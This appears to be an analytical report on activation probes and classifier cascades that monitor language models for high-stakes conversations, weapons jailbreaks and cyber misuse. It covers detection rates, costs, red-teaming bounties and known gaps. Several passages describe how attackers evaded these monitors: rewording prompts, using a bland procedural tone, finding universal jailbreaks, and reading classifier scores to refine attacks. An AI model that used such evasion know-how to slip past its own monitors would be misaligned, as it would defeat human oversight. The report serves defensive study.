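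At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text classifier caught 55%. Kramár and colleagues cite the study as showing that probes reliably detect high-stakes interactions. The probes do rank cases well, but a probe that misses more than half of high-stakes cases couldn't safely decide on its own which responses to block. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using a probe as a first filter, and suggest that false positive rates of 20% to 40% might be acceptable for that purpose. At those rates, a second detector would still have to process at least a fifth of ordinary traffic.

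Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined how such thresholds work in practice, using medical cases from the same study. The aim was to choose a threshold that would, with 95% confidence, keep the false positive rate below a limit α. If a developer has m independent harmless examples, this requires at least

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

A developer needs 59 examples to set a threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 5%, and nearly 3,000 to keep it under 0.1%. Gao had 69, so the thresholds had to be cautious, and the probe missed some high-stakes cases it could otherwise have caught. Although its AUROC was 0.94, it caught only 50% of high-stakes cases under the 5% limit, with an actual false positive rate of about 1%. Under a 10% limit, it caught 65%, with an actual rate of about 2%.

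Gao's results also raise doubts about how much the activations added. A classifier based on words alone also had an AUROC of 0.94, though it caught only 38% of high-stakes cases under the 5% limit. McKenzie and colleagues had found that their probe far outperformed word statistics, but they trained their word-based classifier on the synthetic messages. The medical cases may also be unusually easy to sort by vocabulary.

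Training a probe on examples from the setting where it will run can improve it substantially. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on the four collections that had extra training cases. According to their summary, 32 labelled examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any text classifier in the study. They did not give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same examples, so the result doesn't show that probes benefit more than those classifiers would. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on real data that was closer to their test cases, which may help explain why some of their probes on GPT-4o beat prompting.

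### What the savings include

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a million times fewer arithmetic operations per token than text classifiers of similar accuracy. Their attention probe has two weights for each of the activation's 8,192 numbers, which they count as about 16,000 operations. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter, so a text classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion.

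The estimate assumes that Llama 3.3 70B is already processing the conversation to write a reply. A company that had saved only the text of old conversations would have to run the 70B model on them again, at about 140 billion operations per token, before it could use the probe. The estimate also excludes the computation needed to train the probes and classifiers.

A million-fold reduction in the computation used for monitoring reduces the whole service's computation by much less. By the same method of counting, adding an 8B text classifier to a 70B model increases the total computation by about 11%. Replacing the classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that increase, but the 70B model still needs as much computation as before.

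Operation counts also leave out the time and memory needed to extract activations. Gao measured both on a 7B model and found no detectable delay for single requests and a 0.067% delay when the model processed eight at once. The saved activations took up 4 to 41 mebibytes, depending on the length of the text. *GateWatch* (2026) presents a design for running many detectors beside one model and notes that each must be small and fast enough not to slow the service.

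### Combining the probe with a text classifier

McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade. The probe scored every conversation, and a text classifier then scored those closest to the probe's median score, where the probe was likely to be least certain. The cascade averaged the two scores for these conversations.

For the same amount of computation, the cascade usually did better than the text classifier alone. A cascade in which a fine-tuned 8B model scored only 40% of the conversations matched that model scoring all of them by itself. Even adding a fine-tuned 1B model that was less accurate than the probe improved the results, which supports Patel and Wang's finding that the two kinds of detector make different mistakes. But adding a prompted 1B model reduced the average AUROC well below that of the probe alone. The cascade never beat the prompted 70B model at its best, although it came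 close with much less computation.

This design suits test sets in which half the cases are high-stakes, because the median then falls near the boundary between high and low stakes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary ones, and the text classifier would mostly be used on those. The researchers do not recommend choosing cases this way in a deployed system.

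### From test sets to real traffic

The study did not include live traffic, and GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. A high AUROC therefore means that the probe's scores match GPT-4o's labels, which may differ from a company's definition of high stakes. To check the labels, the study's main contributors rated 20 cases from each test set. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of ratings and with each other on 77.6%. These figures fell to 75% and 58% on the prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and many of those prompts depend on cultural knowledge. The study also removed ambiguous cases, which probably made the test easier than deployment, where a probe has to score every conversation.

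Stakes can also depend on facts that are not in the conversation. The researchers point out that quoting a stock price is routine in most settings but high-stakes when an agent quotes it to a trading company. The probe missed many such cases in the tool conversations. On the mental health posts, it did worse than almost every text classifier and raised false alarms on short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" The researchers could not explain why it did worse overall on these posts.

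"High-stakes" is a broad category, which limits what a company can do when the probe flags a conversation. A frightened patient and someone planning a poisoning may both get high scores, but the patient needs a careful answer and the other person should probably get a refusal. A second detector would have to tell them apart. A probe for a narrower harm can make more of this distinction itself, but it needs a definition of that harm and its own training data.

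The main tests did not include attempts to evade the probe. The researchers found several weaknesses by writing about 100 difficult prompts by hand. The probe flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after they removed the word "emergency". It failed on prompts advocating "responsible money laundering", and its score could fall when a request for ways to harass people followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports similar patterns from an automated search, including false alarms on legal language and misses when harmful requests had a bland, procedural tone. An attacker could find such wording by trial and error, without access to the model's activations.

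The company running the probe does need that access, and it has to keep the probe working as the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes on openly available models after routine updates. Storing a model's weights at lower precision had little effect, but fine-tuning often made the probes unreliable. Tsatsos, by contrast, found that probes stayed about as accurate after further training. Duan repaired the affected probes by realigning the activations, without collecting new labels, but recommends checking probes again after each fine-tuning.

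## Anthropic's probes against weapons-related jailbreaks

Anthropic chose to target help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a much narrower category than high-stakes interactions. The company trains its models to refuse such requests, but a user may still get an answer with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful questions in a domain. In a risk report from February 2026, it reasons that a beginner making a biological weapon would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only briefly would be little help. The company isn't certain of this, and would be less confident in its safeguards if short interactions were enough.

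### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first defence used text classifiers rather than probes. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry and the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and responses for each topic, and the researchers made more by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. They could cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new training data, without waiting to collect real attacks.

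One classifier checked the user's prompt. Another checked the response as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The researchers tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a safeguard to measure how well it works. They invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody had got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

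The prototype tested in the 3,000 hours of attacks refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers trained a lighter version. This version blocked over 95% of a set of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 14% refused by the model without classifiers. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme on the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

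### Reusing the model's computation

A text classifier repeats much of the processing that the guarded model has already done. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to avoid this. They trained detectors on a Claude 3 model's activations, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. The detectors used only the prompt, not the response.

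Two of their probes had the same training and differed only in how they combined token scores. One used mean pooling, which hides a short harmful passage in a long text. The other kept an exponential moving average, a running score that gives recent tokens the most weight:

s_t = 0.5·p_t + 0.5·s_(t−1)

Here p_t is the probe's probability at token t, and s_t is the running score, which starts at 0. The prompt's final score is the highest value that s_t reaches. Suppose ordinary text scores 0.1 per token, so the running score settles near 0.1. One stray token at 0.9 raises it to 0.5, and the next ordinary token brings it back to 0.3. Four tokens in a row at 0.9 instead raise it to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.85. The amount of harmless text around these four tokens does not affect the peak.

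The probe performed much better when scored with a moving average instead of mean pooling. The researchers compared the probes with text classifiers of several sizes, only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. With mean pooling, the probe did worse than the smallest text classifier, which needed about 0.6% as much computation as the guarded model. With the moving average, its performance fell between those of classifiers that needed 2% and 9%. A retrained copy of the model's last layer roughly matched a text classifier that needed 25%. Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The computation figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

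None of the attacks in the test data targeted these detectors. Some came from people who were trying to break other Claude models and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be weaker than text classifiers under direct attack, in part because a probe is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. A cascade may also make attacks easier, because the attacker needs to fool only the probe.

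### Checking questions and answers together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (ICLR 2026) turned this work into a complete system and tested it against live attackers. Cunningham and colleagues had first found that attackers could evade the older classifiers, in large part because one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the response separately, and some responses look harmless unless they are read alongside the prompt.

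The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the prompt as the model writes. This needed 50% more computation than the pair, because a larger model had to process every response. They then put a text classifier about a third as large in front of it, used newer models for both, and made the software more efficient. Together, these changes cut the computation by a factor of 5.4.

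Evading the classifiers often makes the guarded model less useful to the attacker. Two methods of evasion reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But the size of the loss varied so much that the researchers thought attackers could probably find methods with a smaller loss.

### From activations to a running score

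The small text classifier still had to process every exchange, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. The probes for deception and high-stakes conversations used activations from a single layer. Anthropic's probe joins the activations from every layer into one long list for each token, which this section writes as x_t. It then takes the usual weighted sum:

z_t = w·x_t + b

Here z_t is the token's raw score before the sigmoid. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe that used all the layers, and more got past every probe that used fewer layers.

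During training, the researchers replaced each token's score with the average of the last 16 scores:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one token scores +8 by accident and the 15 before it each score −2. Alone, that token would get a probability above 0.999. Averaging all 16 scores gives −1.4, or a probability of about 0.2. A real harmful passage usually raises the scores of many neighbouring tokens, so averaging weakens its signal much less. The researchers tried several window lengths and found that about 16 tokens worked best.

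During deployment, the probe has to update its score with every token the model writes. Averaging the last 16 scores would mean storing them for every conversation in progress, while an exponential moving average needs only the previous average and the new score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe with the 16-token window and deployed it with the moving average. They did not try training with the moving average because the window already worked well and was easy to build.

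Alain and Bengio had recommended saving activations to disk and training probes on the saved copies. Joining all the layers made this slow, because a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer produces about 188,000 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, a single exchange of 20,000 tokens would fill 7.5 gigabytes. Anthropic found that moving this much data took longer than recomputing it, so it ran the model during training instead and fitted several versions of the probe at once.

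### Two conversations with the same opening

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. This causes trouble when a harmful exchange starts innocently. For example, two conversations might open with the same explanation of how vaccines work. If one user then gets help with a weapon and the other revises for an exam, the same opening is labelled "harmful" in the first conversation and "harmless" in the second.

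The two conversations have identical activations at each token of the shared opening, so the probe must give both the same probability, p. The usual penalty is −ln(p) for A and −ln(1 − p) for B. The sum is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.39. If the probe gives the opening a sensible probability of 0.05, the sum rises to 3.05. Ordinary training therefore pushes the probe to treat harm and an innocent explanation as equally likely. A system that acts on each score as it arrives could then stop conversation B before anything had gone wrong.

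Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the penalties with a softmax, the exponential formula that also sets the weights in an attention probe:

α_t = e^(m_t/τ) / (sum of e^(m_s/τ) over all tokens s in the exchange)

loss = sum of α_t × penalty_t

Here τ is the temperature, set to 1. Tokens that the probe scores as harmful get most of the weight, and tokens it scores as harmless get very little unless the whole exchange looks harmless.

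Suppose each conversation consists of an opening and an ending of equal length, and the probe has learned to score A's ending at +3 and B's at −3 (probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05). The table gives the total penalty for both conversations for different probe scores on their shared opening.

| Probability for the shared opening | Ordinary average of penalties | Softmax-weighted penalties |
|---|---|---|
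| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.10 |

Under the ordinary average, the probe does better by giving the opening an intermediate score, but with softmax weights it does much better by scoring the opening as harmless. In conversation A, the opening then has a weight of only 0.0025, so its large penalty of 3.05 adds very little to the loss.

Scoring everything as harmless doesn't avoid the penalty. If the probe gave both parts of A a score of −3, each would have a weight of one half and the penalty for A would be 3.05. False alarms are penalised about as heavily. If the probe scored B's ending at +3, that ending would carry almost all the weight and B's penalty would be about 3.04. This heavy penalty suits a detector that can cut off a response, because a single confident false alarm blocks everything that follows.

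McKenzie and colleagues had used a softmax to combine token scores into one score for a finished text. Anthropic uses it only during training, to weight the penalties. On the fixed set of jailbreaks, probes trained with neither averaging nor softmax weights let the most attacks through. Adding either one improved the probes, and using both worked best.

### How little the probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost with two of Google's openly available Gemma models. They take the larger, Gemma 3 27B, to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each activation. A probe on every layer does one multiplication and one addition per number:

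2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A text classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues estimated a million-fold saving, partly because their probe used only one layer. Both probes add negligible computation.

The reduction in computation for the whole system is smaller, since the cascade still runs a text classifier on suspicious exchanges. If the larger text classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the version without a probe used an average of about 0.43 units: 0.33 for the small classifier, which ran on every exchange, and 0.10 for the larger one, which ran on about 10% of them. A probe as the first stage adds almost no computation, so the average depends almost entirely on the share of exchanges it passes on. In Anthropic's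 trial on live traffic this share was 5.5%, which gives 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of 0.43, in line with the eightfold reduction that the researchers report.

Anthropic also reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the original exchange classifier, but part of that comes from an updated text classifier rather than probes. Anthropic credits this update alone with a threefold saving. It says the finished system adds about 1% extra computation when guarding Claude Opus 4.

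### Why the probe and the text classifier work better together

To compare probes with text classifiers, the researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and ran it on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges from people whose attempts were not in any classifier's training data. They set every detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The probe missed fewer attacks than the small text classifier and nearly matched the larger one, which Anthropic had made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5.

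Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the best result, well ahead of either one alone. Averaging the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. A formula from basic statistics explains why the choice of partner matters. If two detectors' errors have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two detectors' scores reduces the variance by only 5% if their correlation is 0.9, but by 35% if it is 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did. Patel and Wang had seen the same kind of independence in their early probes.

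The cause of the difference is unclear. The probe and the text classifiers learned from similar data, but the probe uses the activations of the larger guarded model, while each text classifier has its own smaller network. The researchers conclude that the probe picks up complementary signals, but they do not identify them. They also chose the best mixing weight for each pair using the test set, which inflates the results for all the combinations. The effect is probably small for the probe combined with the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

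Anthropic's public summary goes further and describes probes as harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. The experiments do not establish this, since the 7,000 exchanges came from attacks on other defences and the later red-teaming tested the probe and the text classifier as one system. Researchers would need to attack the probe separately to find out whether it is the stronger part of that system or, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had feared, the weaker one.

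### The finished cascade

The finished system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores each exchange continuously while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The probe therefore influences the final decision as well as determining which exchanges to escalate. Suppose a disguised harmful exchange scores +3 on the probe and −1 on the text classifier. The combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, or a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.27 from the text classifier alone. The text classifier can also correct the probe. If a harmless biology question scores +1 on the probe and −4 on the text classifier, the combined score is −1.25, and the probability falls from the probe's 0.73 to 0.22.

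Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage escalated 5.5% of traffic and the second flagged 0.05% of all traffic, clearing more than 99% of the exchanges it received. These figures measure the system's cost and how often it would interrupt users. Nobody knows how many exchanges were harmful, so the figures don't show what share of them the system catches.

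The next table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The last column, added for this report, uses the number of vulnerabilities and attempts to estimate the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count.

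| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | Production traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
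| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The reduction in computation is clearly very large, but the improvement in refusals depends on which systems are compared. Anthropic's summary describes an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. But a later version of the older classifiers had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the cascade with the probe. The figures also come from different periods, and the one for the newest system comes from a trial in which it did not actually refuse anything.

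### How much the red-teaming proves

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues say this system was the most robust they tested.

One discovered vulnerability is too few to support that ranking. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a steady rate, one in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the measured rates of all three earlier systems. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and red-teamers would find one or none almost half the time. At the rate of the oldest system, the average would be 3.7, and they would still find one or none about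 12% of the time. The evidence is consistent with the new system being about as hard to break as its predecessor while using an eighth of the compute.

The interval understates the uncertainty because the attempts were not independent. They averaged nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. The researchers counted attempts only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude those using the free access for other purposes. The count therefore depends partly on how readily each classifier refuses.

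The four tests differed in other ways. The oldest classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems Claude Opus 4, and the final one Claude Sonnet 4.5. In comparing the first two systems, the researchers argued that the choice of model mattered little because the classifiers largely determine how hard the system is to break. For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. The better practice material should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, but the lower pay for partial successes may have left fewer people looking.

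A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is also weak evidence that the most capable attackers would fail. Nobody in the programme found one for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* adds to this doubt. The company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and it took one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

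Outside testers have also attacked Anthropic's safeguards, sometimes with more information than a bounty hunter would normally have. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company let red-teamers from the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies see the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it has changed its classifiers repeatedly and generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those reported privately by bounty hunters and outside testers.

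### Traffic that the detector never checked

During the first red-teaming programme, an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. As a result, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap, based on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting switched off both the blocking classifiers and the records of flagged traffic on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and its staff read 62 flagged transcripts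 that weren't part of deliberate red-teaming and a random sample of 30 that were. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

The 0.05% flag rate and the red-teaming results both describe traffic on which the classifiers were running, so neither would have revealed this gap. After finding the gap, Anthropic considered itself more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about.

### False alarms on science questions

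Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, though they give no figures. Their method of setting thresholds could easily hide this problem, because WildChat consists of general conversation. A detector can flag only 0.1% of it and still flag a much larger share of biologists' questions.

An overall rate on live traffic has the same weakness. If 1% of exchanges concern biology or chemistry and all of the system's flags fall among them, a flag rate of 0.05% across all traffic means that the system stops 5% of those exchanges. The text classifier can overrule some of the probe's false alarms, but the probe has slightly more than half the weight in the final score.

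In some of these cases, Anthropic vets organisations by hand and lets approved users work without the classifiers, according to the February report. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. These figures exclude a separate service for people with US security clearances. Attackers might try to steal an exempt user's account.

The trade-off became sharper as the models grew more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately set the biology classifiers to block almost all biology questions and pass them to a less capable model. The false alarms at launch came from this cautious choice of what to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier.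 In its tests, this cut the number of biology questions passed to the other model by about 85%. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked after the update, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not say whether these classifiers include a probe.

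## Anthropic's cyber-misuse detectors, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5

Programmers and security staff look for software flaws every day, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask how to spread a nerve agent. Security work is dual use, because knowing about a flaw can help an owner repair it or an intruder break in. A detector that blocked all of this work would shut out many of the people it should protect. Anthropic introduced its first cyber-specific probes in February 2026 to track misuse. By June it was using a probe to help block requests automatically, and a reported way around the safeguards led the US government to restrict the model.

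### Six probes for Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested how well it could find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company gave the model a simulated computer with open-source programs and standard analysis tools, but no special instructions for using the tools. They found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities this way, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, Claude read the history of past changes, found one that had fixed a security problem, and looked for similar code that nobody had fixed. An attacker could use the same method. Logan Graham, who leads the team responsible for the tests, described a race between attackers and defenders in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, and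 said the company wanted defenders to have the tools as soon as possible.

Anthropic released the probes together with the model. According to Carlini and colleagues, the probes run while the model writes a response and let the company detect specific harms across a large volume of traffic. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says there are six probes and that they help it track different forms of misuse.

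According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company decided to strengthen its monitoring because its existing tests could no longer measure how much further the model's cyber abilities went. The model had solved nearly every task in Cybench, a set of security exercises, when allowed 30 attempts at each. Anthropic made this decision even though its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more dangerous, had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities.

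Neither announcement identifies the six forms of misuse or gives the probes' training data, thresholds or error rates, so even the basic design is hard to judge. If each of six probes wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless responses, together they could flag up to 0.6%, depending on how often their mistakes overlapped. Anthropic may have set stricter thresholds to allow for this, or accepted the extra false alarms because staff or another detector would check them.

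At this stage, Anthropic said only that it might introduce real-time blocking. Carlini and colleagues warned that blocking would cause friction for legitimate research and some defensive work, and promised to work with security researchers on the problem. *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's approach to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on the same day. OpenAI delayed full access for software developers and reserved some sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. Anthropic later combined detection with a vetting scheme of its own.

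### From tracking to blocking

Anthropic's next major advance in cyber capabilities was Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners for defensive work. Before releasing models of this class more widely, Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* explains that these safeguards automatically blocked requests that indicated prohibited or high-risk security uses. Anthropic had also experimented with weakening the model's cyber skills during training. According to ITPro, Anthropic invited professionals who needed the model for vulnerability research, penetration testing or red-teaming to join a Cyber Verification Program.

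Users soon complained about false alarms. SC Media, citing The Register, describes more than 30 complaints in April 2026 on the public issue tracker for Claude Code. Users said the system had flagged ordinary software development, security teaching materials and research on protein structures. Some said it ignored exemptions they had received when they used Claude through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model.

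The thirty complaints show that false alarms affected more than security professionals, but not how often they occurred, because most affected users probably never complained and nobody reported the total number of conversations. The complaint about exemptions also points to a failure that a more accurate detector wouldn't fix. If the surrounding software doesn't recognise a verified user, that user will be blocked even when the detector classifies the request as intended.

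### How the detectors on Fable 5 work

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

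Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models confirms that the cyber safeguards include a probe. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a language model. This cascade is based on the one Anthropic had built against weapons-related jailbreaks.

Anthropic trained the detectors on harmful exchanges about cyberattacks, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Automated red-teaming systems then generated new attacks, which the company added to the training data over several rounds. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, running commands and acting on the results, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

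Anthropic also uses the word "classifier" for the new safeguards that cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and the development of rival frontier models. The card doesn't specify whether these safeguards read activations or text, so its description of the cyber system doesn't show that every Fable 5 classifier contains a probe.

The card also gives one measure of how often the cyber detectors flag undisguised attack work. ExploitBench is a benchmark built from 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. A model receives a vulnerable version and tries to build an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The test included five attempts at each vulnerability under each of two conditions, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts.

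If the episodes were independent, three misses in 410 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.15% to 2.1%. The real uncertainty is larger because each vulnerability appeared ten times, so the episodes were not independent. Nothing in the benchmark disguises its purpose from the detector, so it tests coverage rather than resistance to jailbreaks.

The flag came after an average of 27 turns, where a turn is one step of the model's work and each episode allowed up to 300. Successful detection can be hard to define in agent work, because stopping an attack at turn 27 may prevent all the harm if the model has only been reading code, but very little if it has already found what the attacker needed. The flag rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

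### What happens after a flag

When the system flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, it sends the request to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. By default, developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, but they can choose to have a fallback model answer instead.

With a fallback, a programmer whose harmless request triggers the detector still gets an answer from a capable model, so Anthropic can tolerate many more false alarms than if every flag led to a refusal. This applies less to API users who have not set up a fallback, because their software may stop working partway through a task.

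The fallback also limits what an attacker can gain. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, because the detectors fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests. That conclusion depends on the detectors also firing when someone tries to evade them.

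Telling users that a request was flagged can help attackers learn which wordings get through. But if the intervention is hidden, a user whose code works badly can't tell whether the model made a mistake or a detector intervened. Anthropic's safeguard against helping rival developers build frontier models initially had this second problem, because it reduced Fable 5's usefulness for such work without telling users or switching models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Soon after launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cyber and biology.

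Besides the automated response, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, controls access, and looks for patterns of misuse after conversations have ended. This later review can catch someone who splits an attack into many harmless-looking requests, which a detector that judges one exchange at a time may miss.

### Four categories of security work

In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. It divides security work into four categories.

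| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
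| Benign use | Debugging, writing secure code, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false alarm |

A separate group of activities, including ordinary fraud and cheating in games, falls outside these detectors' scope. Other classifiers cover some of them.

In the second category, a hired tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request about the same kind of system. If nothing else in the conversation differs, neither a probe nor a text classifier can tell them apart, however much it is trained. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what permission, which is why it needs a verification programme as well as a detector.

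The boundary between the second and third categories depends partly on whether other widely available models could find the same vulnerability. A detector trained in June may therefore be out of date by September because a competitor has released a better model, even if neither Fable 5 nor its users have changed. The detector also has to judge how hard a vulnerability is to find, often before Fable 5 has found it. Fable 5's activations might contain some information about difficulty, but they can't contain current information about what other companies' models can do.

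For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic kept Fable 5's safeguards but began allowing all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the search for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the form that computers run, because attackers do this more often. A company usually has the source code of its own programs, while an outsider often has only the binary. Anthropic made the same change in Fable 5.1.

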